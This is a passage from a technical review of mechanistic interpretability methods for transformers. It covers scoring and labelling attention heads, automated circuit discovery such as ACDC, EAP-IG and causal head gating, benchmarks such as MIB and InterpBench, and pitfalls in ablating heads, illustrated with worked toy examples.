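Elhelo and Geva tested the scores in two ways, and report results for every model except Phi-2. First, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about France", applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last word, and computed the same score from these outputs. The two scores agreed well. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names, though only 0.36 for giving a word's last letter. Some agreement is built in, because both scores multiply by the same OV and unembedding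 matrices. But the scores from prompts also reflect real residual streams and the heads' normal attention patterns.

The second test was causal. Elhelo and Geva set the highest-scoring heads for an operation to zero at the last position of a prompt that requires it, such as "The capital of France is". They compared the result with removing the same number of random heads, and with the effect on control tasks that need other operations. These are some of the results, as accuracies:

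| Model and operation | Heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, word to first letter | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.67 |
| GPT-2 xl, object to category | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
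| Pythia 6.9B, adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.68, 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads stops the model from naming capitals but leaves its other abilities intact, while removing random heads does almost nothing. In GPT-2 xl, by contrast, removing the heads for "object to category" (such as tiger to animal) hurt the control task nearly as much as the target task. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads for pronouns made no difference. Other heads may have taken over, or the model may do this task some other way.

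However, the experiment involved removing many more heads than MAPS usually labels. Elhelo and Geva removed heads with scores above zero in ranked order, up to a limit of 150 (250 for the 70-billion-parameter model), and stopped early if accuracy reached zero. In Pythia 12B, they removed 75 heads for country to capital, but only 31 had passed the threshold. In Llama-3.1 8B, they removed 150 heads for first letters, of which 15 had the label. The test therefore shows that the ranking finds heads that matter as a group, but not that removing only the 15 labelled heads would cause the same damage, let alone that each deserves its label.

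### Letting GPT-4o write the label

A list of known operations will miss whatever nobody thought of including. For this reason MAPS has a second mode, in which a language model describes what the head does. The difficulty is choosing which of the billions of entries to show it. The highest entries in the table are a poor choice, because they favour tokens with long embedding vectors and may all come from a few rows. Elhelo and Geva instead look for the tokens that the head's OV circuit amplifies most, relative to their original length:

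$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert W_O W_V e_t \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The method lists the five words that the head promotes most for each of the 30 tokens with the highest $\sigma_t$, and GPT-4o then describes the pattern or answers "Unclear". For example, one head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", and GPT-4o described it as extending periods of time. In GPT-2 xl, the entries selected this way overlap with the highest entries in the table by only 1 per cent on average, so using the highest entries instead would have given GPT-4o an almost entirely different list.

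Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of them. The share was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers.

Five graduate students then checked the answers for 272 of the heads. They counted a pattern as real if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 rows. In 80 per cent of cases, GPT-4o correctly identified whether there was a pattern. When there was one, it nearly always detected it, and the students rated fewer than 2 per cent of its descriptions as poor.

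The 80 per cent figure makes the labels look better than they are. In 87 per cent of the errors, or about 47 of the 272 heads, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of this sample too, it produced about 169 descriptions, and about 28 per cent of those were errors of this kind. A pipeline that keeps the descriptions and discards the "Unclear" answers would keep all of these errors.

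The students were also judging whether the description matched the list, not whether the head does what the description says when the model runs. They could see GPT-4o's description as they judged, which may have helped them find a pattern. An easy way to measure the problem without human judges is to give the describing model lists with no real pattern, for example by exchanging the promoted words between heads at random. The model's false-alarm rate is the share of these lists for which it finds a theme. Elhelo and Geva do not report such a test.

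### Comparing a head's outputs with text

One can also label a head from its outputs on real inputs, rather than its weights, by finding words or sentences whose vectors point in the same direction. An early example used CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the caption "a picture of a dog". *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) compares each head's contribution to the image vector directly with text, since that contribution lies in the same space.

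Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a head's outputs on many images and a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. It computes the dot product of every description with every output and picks the description whose dot products vary most from image to image. It then removes that description's direction from the outputs and the other descriptions, and repeats. For example, suppose that on three images a head's outputs have dot products of 5, 5 and 5 with "a photograph" and 0, 4 and 0 with "an isosceles triangle". TextSpan picks "an isosceles triangle" because the head's output in that direction distinguishes the images, while its output in the "a photograph" direction is the same for all three.

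One head's top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere, which makes "shapes" an easy label. Other heads seemed to specialise in colours, counting or places. Gandelsman and colleagues also used the labels on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. When they removed the heads associated with that clue, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 48 to 73 per cent. This is good evidence that those heads carried the clue, but it doesn't test the labels of the other heads. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* later automated the labelling. In that 2024 study, five heads were labelled by hand and ChatGPT labelled the rest from their TextSpan lists.

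*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that generate text, with the unembedding vectors as the pool. At each step, the algorithm picks the token whose vector best matches the unexplained part of the head's outputs across all examples at once, then refits the outputs using all the tokens picked so far. The logit lens amounts to one step of this on a single example. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also relates the algorithm to TextSpan. On trivia questions, the algorithm picked "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February" for one head of Mistral-7B, and "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English" for another.

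To find heads for a given concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the pool to words for that concept and measure how much of the variance in each head's outputs these words explain. In a test with country names, they picked the highest-scoring heads using one set of questions, then reversed the sign of those heads' outputs on another set. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 per cent of the total, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Ten random sets of heads, matched by layer, had no significant effect when reversed.

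They also tried a simpler selection rule, which takes the heads whose outputs give country names the highest average logit. Reversing those heads hurt performance on country questions and other questions equally. The simpler rule had selected heads that mattered for answering questions but had no special connection with countries, and any pipeline that labels heads by their logit-lens scores could make the same mistake.

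The gap between the two rules was smaller in a second experiment, on offensive language. On one set of prompts, reversing 32 heads cut toxic output to 49 per cent of its usual level under the variance rule and 68 per cent under the simpler one. With eight heads, the simpler rule did slightly better, cutting it to 81 per cent rather than 83.

### Scoring heads by the answer they write

LOCOS, the score proposed in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, uses the direction of one particular word, the correct answer. It also includes the attention weights, which MAPS ignores. When the model produces the answer token $y$, the head's contribution from position $j$ is

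$$\phi_j = A_j \; u_y \cdot W_O v_j$$

where $A_j$ is the attention to that position. The researchers illustrate this with a text about where Yuki lives and a question to which the answer is "Yuki". One head gives the relevant words 30 per cent of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so it scores about 0. Another gives them only 8 per cent but scores 1.3.

The final score is the total contribution from the needle minus what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average. In another made-up example, a needle of 12 tokens in a context of 3,000 contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 together. The score is then

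$$4.7 - \frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 = 4.7 - 0.23 = 4.47$$

To test the ranking, the researchers replaced the queries of the top heads with each head's average query, so that the heads no longer looked for anything in particular. They measured performance on questions that share no wording with the needle, using a score for overlap with the correct answer. Qwen3-8B started at 0.401:

| Heads chosen by | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
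|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| The usual retrieval score, on literal copying | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| The usual retrieval score, on these questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In four of the other five models, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero.

The usual retrieval score rewards only literal copying, so it was bound to do badly on these questions. A fairer comparison keeps the LOCOS formula but replaces $\phi_j$ with attention alone. On Qwen3-8B, this attention-only version brought the score down to 0.148, so about half of LOCOS's advantage over the usual score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the other half from looking at what the head writes. The two versions did about equally well on two models, and the attention-only version picked the more damaging heads on Gemma-3-27B.

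This test may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them naturally lowers it. To address this, the researchers also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which did no harm. They interpret these as heads that raise the answer's logit just as strongly, but from text outside the needle. However, as they note in an appendix, a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit. Removing heads of this second kind should not hurt, so the control is inconclusive unless one knows how many of the bottom 50 they make up.

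The tests on other tasks are more convincing. After the same ablation, the models could still do simple arithmetic and recall well-known facts. On two benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to select heads, Qwen3-8B's scores fell from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. Across all six models, however, ablating the heads LOCOS selected did the most damage in only half of the comparisons.

The score is less reliable as a label for single heads. The researchers also ranked heads by activation patching, restoring one head at a time in a run where the needle was missing or scrambled. The top ten heads by LOCOS score and the top ten by patching shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Their conclusion that the top LOCOS heads should be treated as a group that matters collectively seems right.

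### Comparing heads with each other

A researcher can also do without words and ask which heads have similar weights. If a new head resembles a known induction head, perhaps it deserves the same label. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of it. The head's queries, keys and values each read from a 64-dimensional subspace as well. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two such subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

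$$PK = \lVert U^T U' \rVert_F^2$$

which means the sum of the squares of all the entries in $U^T U'$. If one head writes only to the first and second directions of the residual stream, and a later head's queries read only the second and third, the kernel is 1, because they share one direction. For GPT-2 small it can range from 0 to 64.

Even two random subspaces overlap a little. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an average overlap of $64^2/768$, or 5.33, and their formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. They warn against using this as a significance test, because even the kinds of weights whose overlaps look most random have a visibly different spread from the one the formula gives. Such a test would make a value of 6 look highly significant.

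Elhage and colleagues had earlier proposed a composition score, which gives more weight to the directions in which a head writes or reads most strongly, whereas the projection kernel counts all directions equally. To compare the two, Yamagiwa and colleagues took 36 heads of GPT-2 small with known labels, mostly from the indirect-object circuit, and ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by similarity. They moved down the ranking and recorded precision (the share of the heads found so far that have a label) and recall (the share of the 36 found so far). A perfect ranking would give an area of 1 under the resulting curve, and a random one would give about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

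| Method | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA (a general similarity measure) | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |

The projection kernel is clearly better than the composition score, which does little better than chance here. But this task only involves detecting whether a head has *some* label. Passing a label from one head to another requires finding pairs with the *same* label, and on that task the area under the curve was just 0.047. That is still well above chance, because such pairs are very rare (only 15 of 10,296 are pairs of induction heads). Even so, averaged over the ranking, about 19 in 20 of the pairs the method suggests are wrong.

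Yamagiwa and colleagues say that the kernel doesn't directly identify what a head does, but they give a good example of how to use it. Head 4.7 had unusually high overlap with many other heads, which made them suspect that it attends to its own position and passes on what it finds there. They then measured its attention and found that it does.

### Baselines for similarity

Even a head made of random numbers would promote some word most strongly for "France". Elhelo and Geva checked for this by running MAPS on random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real ones. No random matrix passed the 15 per cent threshold in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, five passed, compared with 250 real heads, so chance alone explains few of the labels.

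Unlike the random matrices, a real OV matrix can write only to a small subspace, so a head may promote much the same words whatever its input. A Pythia head that promoted the same ten capitals for every country would score 10/32 on the country–capital pairs, or 31 per cent, which is twice the threshold, without connecting any country with its own capital. A head that always promotes "he", "she", "it" and "they" could score 100 per cent on nouns and pronouns.

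Shuffling the pairs exposes such heads. If France is paired with Cairo and Egypt with Paris, a real country-to-capital head should score close to zero, while a head that promotes capitals in general scores as well as before. But this test also depends on $k$. With $k = 1$, the toy head scores 1 on the real pairs and 0 on the shuffled ones, but with $k = 2$ it scores 1 on both, since both capitals are in its top two. Elhelo and Geva report no test with shuffled pairs. Their ablations are unlikely to distinguish the two kinds of head, because removing heads that promote capitals in general could also stop the model from naming the right one.

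Shared directions cause a similar problem for cosine similarity. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, all of it from the first entry. If every word vector has a 3 there, every pair of words will look similar. If the average vector is (3, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Yamagiwa and colleagues centre the unembedding vectors before they look for the words closest to a head's subspace, and TextSpan's ranking by variance gives some of the same protection. A pipeline that does neither should at least report the head's similarity to random words.

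No baseline of this kind can show when a head attends to the words in question. In GPT-2 small, MAPS gives head 8.11 a score of 0.88 for copying names. Elhelo and Geva found that the head's actual output scored only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt that lists names and repeats each one. The label describes something the head can do, and only running the model on ordinary text can show how often the head does it. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried this for head 10.6, whose closest words are mostly about politics. They averaged its effect on word probabilities over a large collection of web text and found nothing they could interpret, perhaps because most of the text had nothing to do with politics.

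## Selecting a candidate set automatically

After scoring and labelling the heads, a pipeline has to select which to test on a particular behaviour. It can take the top heads under a relevant label, or search for components that affect the task and label them afterwards.

Starting from labels takes little compute, but it finds only functions that somebody anticipated. On the indirect-object task, the scores for repeated text would pick out duplicate-token heads and induction heads. They would miss the S-inhibition heads, which attend from the final word to the repeated name, because none of them measures that pattern. The candidate set would also include heads that show the right pattern on random text but play no part in the task.

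A search should find the S-inhibition heads, since changing their output changes the logit difference. But it can miss heads when others compensate for their removal, as happened when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. It also shows only that a component matters. A researcher still has to work out what each component does, and will be tempted to assign a role to every head the search found.

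### Removing connections one at a time

Most search methods work on connections between components, called edges, rather than on whole heads. Each component has an edge to every later one because they all share the residual stream. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small (heads, MLPs, the input and the output) and about 32,000 edges, treating a head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

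Testing an edge takes two prompts, a clean one that brings out the behaviour and a contrast one that doesn't. To patch the edge, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives the receiving component the sending component's output from the contrast prompt.

Conmy and colleagues automated this in 2023 with a method called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and patches one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the output by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes that edge permanently. The remaining edges are the circuit. Each test needs its own run of the model, so in Khadka's experiments on ten behaviours, ACDC took between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs per behaviour.

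The result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose two heads each contribute 1.5 to a quantity $x$ on the clean prompt and nothing on the contrast prompt, and the task metric is

$$L(x) = \min(x, 1)$$

so that anything above 1 makes no difference. With both heads, $x$ is 3 and the metric is 1. ACDC patches the first head, $x$ falls to 1.5, the metric stays at 1, and the head goes. Patching the second head now takes the metric to 0, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, it would have kept the first head instead. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, but each leaves out half of what the model does.

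### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching avoids the thousands of runs by using a gradient. Let $x_u$ be the sender's output on the clean prompt, $x'_u$ its output on the contrast prompt, and $x_v$ the receiver's input on the clean prompt. Patching the edge changes the receiver's input by $x'_u - x_u$. If we write the task metric $L$ as a function of that input and replace the curve with its tangent, we get

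$$L(x_v + x'_u - x_u) \approx L(x_v) + (x'_u - x_u)^T \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

The edge's score is the estimated drop in the metric, which is the value before patching minus the value after:

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^T \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the method. Two forward passes provide all the activations and one backward pass provides all the gradients, so the compute required hardly depends on the number of edges.

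The tangent is a good guide only if the curve is nearly straight between the two values, and $\min(x, 1)$ isn't. Suppose now that a single head supplies all of $x$:

| Clean $x$ | Contrast $x$ | True drop | Gradient at the clean value | Estimate | Integrated gradients, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 3 | −0.1 | 1 | −2.1 | −0.42 | −0.13 |

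In the top row the head is responsible for the whole behaviour, but the curve is flat at the clean value, so the estimate is zero and the search drops the head. In the bottom row the head hardly matters, and the estimate is 21 times too large. A search that ranks edges by the size of their scores would therefore pick the wrong head.

The last two columns come from a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over $m$ points on the line from the contrast value to the clean one:

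$$s_{IG}(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^T \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v} \bigg|_{x'_v + \frac{k}{m}(x_v - x'_v)}$$

In the one-head example, the average approaches the exact value as $m$ grows, because the integral of a slope is the total change in height. Researchers often use five steps. They move either the prompt's embeddings or the internal activations along the line, and the two versions can rank edges differently.

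Integrated gradients also help with the two redundant heads in the ACDC example. Patching either head alone changes nothing, so an exact measurement gives both a score of 0. The average gradient along the line is about 1/3, so EAP-IG gives each head a score of about 0.5.

EAP-IG is still an approximation, and Khadka notes that its inventors found only a weak correlation between its scores and the true effects of edges. In Khadka's comparison, 100 edges chosen by EAP-IG were enough to predict that a war's end date comes after its start date. But on the indirect-object task, EAP-IG needed 1,000 edges to match the faithfulness that ACDC reached with 211.

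### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) searches over whole heads and needs no contrast prompts. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, before the output projection mixes the heads. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the gates to make the correct text in a dataset more probable. Each head has only one number to learn, so fitting the gates takes minutes even for a model with billions of parameters.

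A gate near 1 is ambiguous, however. The head may be necessary, or it may have no effect on the task, in which case nothing moves its gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice, with a small push in opposite directions. They minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate (the inverse sigmoid, clipped so that the push stays weak). A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards 1 and gives a set of gates $G^+$. A negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0 and gives $G^-$. Both fits start from the same gates, which come from an earlier fit with $\lambda = 0$, so that any difference between them should come from the push.

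Each head then gets three scores. Here they are for three imaginary heads:

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1 - G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Head A stays on despite the push to remove it, so it facilitates the task. Head B stays off despite the push to keep it, so it interferes. Head C goes wherever the push sends it. (One passage in the paper swaps $G^+$ and $G^-$ in the last formula, which would give head C a score near zero.)

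Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. To validate the scores, they worked down each ranking and compared the model's performance with the heads switched on and off. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left. But they kept the other gates at $G^+$, a setting they had also used to compute the scores, so the agreement is weaker evidence about what each head does in the ordinary model, where every gate is 1.

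They also repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, and the roles turned out to be unstable. These are the percentages of heads in Llama 3.1-8B with a score of at least 0.5:

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
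| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This fits the toy example, where either of two heads is enough. It also means that a "facilitating" label from a single run describes one solution the optimiser found and doesn't establish a property of the head.

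A comparison with activation patching is more reassuring. Earlier studies had used patching to find heads that carry information about the task or handle abstract patterns such as ABA. In Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, these heads had much higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues took each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, which raises every head's score, but they did the same for the comparison heads.

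The method doesn't show what a head computes, though a contrastive version narrows it down. Nam and colleagues wrote six word tasks, such as giving a plural, in two formats. One format has ten worked examples, and the other has an instruction with a single example. They fitted gates on five tasks to destroy performance in one format and preserve it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. For plurals, the gates meant to destroy instruction-following cut accuracy on instructions from 98 per cent to 0, but accuracy on worked examples only from 98 to 92. The gates meant to destroy performance on worked examples cut accuracy there to 0, but they also cut accuracy on instructions to 21 per cent. Accuracy in the preserved format held up on four of the six tasks when that format was worked examples, and on three when it was instructions. These held-out tests give some evidence that the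 gates in *Causal Head Gating* are specific to one format, but not for every task. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) has since used the same three roles to find heads behind overconfident errors.

### Learning to search

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka's MechRL instead uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to prune circuits in GPT-2 small. At each step, the network either removes some edges or stops. It receives a reward for every edge it removes and a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. After training on twelve behaviours, it found reasonably faithful circuits for seven new ones.

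For now, MechRL is more a demonstration than a practical tool. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. One use of MechRL takes about 2,500 runs of the model, but Khadka first trained it further on each new behaviour in that comparison. This extra training took about 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC's entire search. MechRL also considers only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it can't recover any that EAP-IG discards. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges.

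### Models with a known circuit

Measuring how many of a search's results are false positives requires a model whose real circuit is known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train such models in *InterpBench*. They take a small program and assign each of its steps to a head or MLP in a new transformer. During training, they replace a component's output with its value from another input, and penalise the model unless its answer changes exactly as the program's would. They also replace the outputs of unassigned components, and penalise any change in the answer. Without this second penalty, unassigned heads ended up affecting the answer. The collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified indirect-object circuit.

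Each search method ranks the edges and is scored by AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the real circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. On 16 of the models, ACDC was significantly better than plain edge attribution patching but not significantly different from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, perhaps because the models had been trained to perfect accuracy. Such small gradients correspond to the flat part of the curve in the toy example, so plain attribution may do worse here than in ordinary models. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

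### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, score circuits by faithfulness. If $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the contrast prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

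where $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every component ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model −2 and the circuit 3.4, then $f$ is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

A large circuit can easily reach 0.9, so Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at sizes from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards and combine the results in two ways. One is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, where 0 is a perfect score. The other is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. This second score can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers. The best method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 scored 2.43, so its circuits did the task far more decisively than the full model. The second measure is therefore useful for finding heads that help with the task, but a high score doesn't mean that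 a circuit behaves like the model.

The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues with newer ones from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark. The first column of figures shows the AUROC on a model with a known indirect-object circuit (higher is better). The other columns show distances from $f = 1$ (lower is better).

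| Method | Known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
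| EAP-IG, moving the embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The exact measurement does very well on GPT-2 but does worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They point out that it tests each edge alone, so it may poorly predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

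The low scores for whole nodes matter for head labelling, where the candidates are usually heads. But the scores could be low even if the method picks the right heads. The benchmark counts a head as all of its outgoing edges, so a set of heads reaches the edge limit quickly.

The method in the last row re-ran the scoring on random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. This filter is sensible and any pipeline could use it, although the full method did much worse than plain attribution on multiple choice in Llama.

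A good faithfulness score can also mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the worse of two equally large circuits scored higher in 13 to 24 per cent of comparisons, depending on the search method. Some researchers therefore check how many known heads a circuit includes. MechRL's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named for six behaviours. But with roughly 500 to 1,200 edges in a graph of 158 nodes, these circuits could easily include most of the nodes, so their high recall means little unless their precision is also high.

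### Choices to fix before the search

A user must choose the prompts, the contrast prompts, the metric, the size of the set and the stopping rule. These choices partly determine what the search finds.

The choice of contrast prompts probably matters most. If a component has the same output on both prompts, $x_u - x'_u$ is zero and so is its score, however much the behaviour depends on it. For example, a search that only swaps the names in the indirect-object sentence will miss a head that signals "a person comes next".

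Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, show how much the choice of contrast can change the resulting circuit. They studied how a small model, GPT-Neo-125M, recites passages from its training data. One set of contrasts isolated the moment when the model starts to recite, and another compared continuing a recitation with leaving it. The circuits for starting could also keep a recitation going, but the circuits for continuing couldn't start one, so it would have been misleading to call either "the memorisation circuit".

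Lasy and colleagues also had to choose between inserting contrast activations into the clean run and doing the reverse, and between several metrics. For the size, they used a binary search to find the smallest set of edges with at least 85 per cent of the full model's performance. A rule like this is easy to write down in advance. (Binary search can miss the smallest set if faithfulness doesn't rise steadily with size, which may happen when some edges hurt performance.)

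Choosing after seeing the results produces false positives, because each alternative is another chance to succeed by luck. Suppose a user tries three sets of contrast prompts, two metrics and four set sizes, and accepts a circuit if it passes a test that a worthless set passes 5 per cent of the time. With 24 independent attempts, the chance that at least one worthless set passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} = 0.71$$

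Real attempts overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent.

Khadka's results contain a milder case. When edges were ranked by their effect on the logit difference, EAP-IG reached a faithfulness of 0.9 on completing Python documentation but fell just short on naming capitals. When edges were ranked by their effect on the whole output distribution, it succeeded on capitals but fell short on documentation. Khadka reports both, but someone who picked the better metric for each behaviour after seeing the results could have reported two successes.

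Random seeds give researchers the same freedom. In Llama 3.1-8B, more than two thirds of the heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one of the ten gating runs, so a researcher who expected a particular head to matter could probably find a run to support it. A pipeline should therefore save its settings before the search, record every run including the failures, and test the final set on data not used in any of these choices. MIB enforces this last step with a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names that don't appear in the training data.

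## Ablating a head correctly

Once a pipeline has its candidate set, it ablates the heads and measures how much worse the model does at the task. Removing exactly one head takes some care. The measured damage also depends on what the researcher replaces the head with and how they score the model's output.

### Before or after the output projection

Model code usually joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector before the output projection mixes them. To remove a head, a researcher has to zero its part of that vector before the projection.

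Take a layer with two heads and a residual stream of four entries, or channels. Head A produces (2, 1) and head B produces (1, 3), so the long vector is (2, 1, 1, 3). Suppose the output projection turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\\5\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns of the matrix multiply head A's numbers and the last two multiply head B's, so we can work out what each head writes:

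| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by head A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Written by head B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer output | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Output after zeroing A's numbers before the projection | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Output after zeroing channels 1 and 2 after the projection | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Zeroing before the projection removes all of the output of head A, the head being ablated, and leaves head B's output unchanged. Zeroing after the projection removes only part of each head's output, and in this example it removes more from head B's than from head A's.

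In GPT-2 small, it is easy to ablate the wrong vector because the concatenated head outputs and the attention layer's output both have 768 entries. Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a function that runs when the model reaches a certain module and can change its inputs or outputs. To ablate a head, the hook has to go on the input of the output projection, which sits inside the attention module. A hook on the attention module's output acts too late, because the projection has already combined the heads. Code that zeroes entries 0 to 63 runs without an error and changes the model's predictions in either place.

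Huang found the late hook in an existing program and measured how much difference it made. The model was given a four-word sequence followed by its first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, once with each hook, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, so the late hook gave almost no information about what the heads contribute. The two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads, though two random lists of five would also share none 84 per cent of the time. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again shared no heads.

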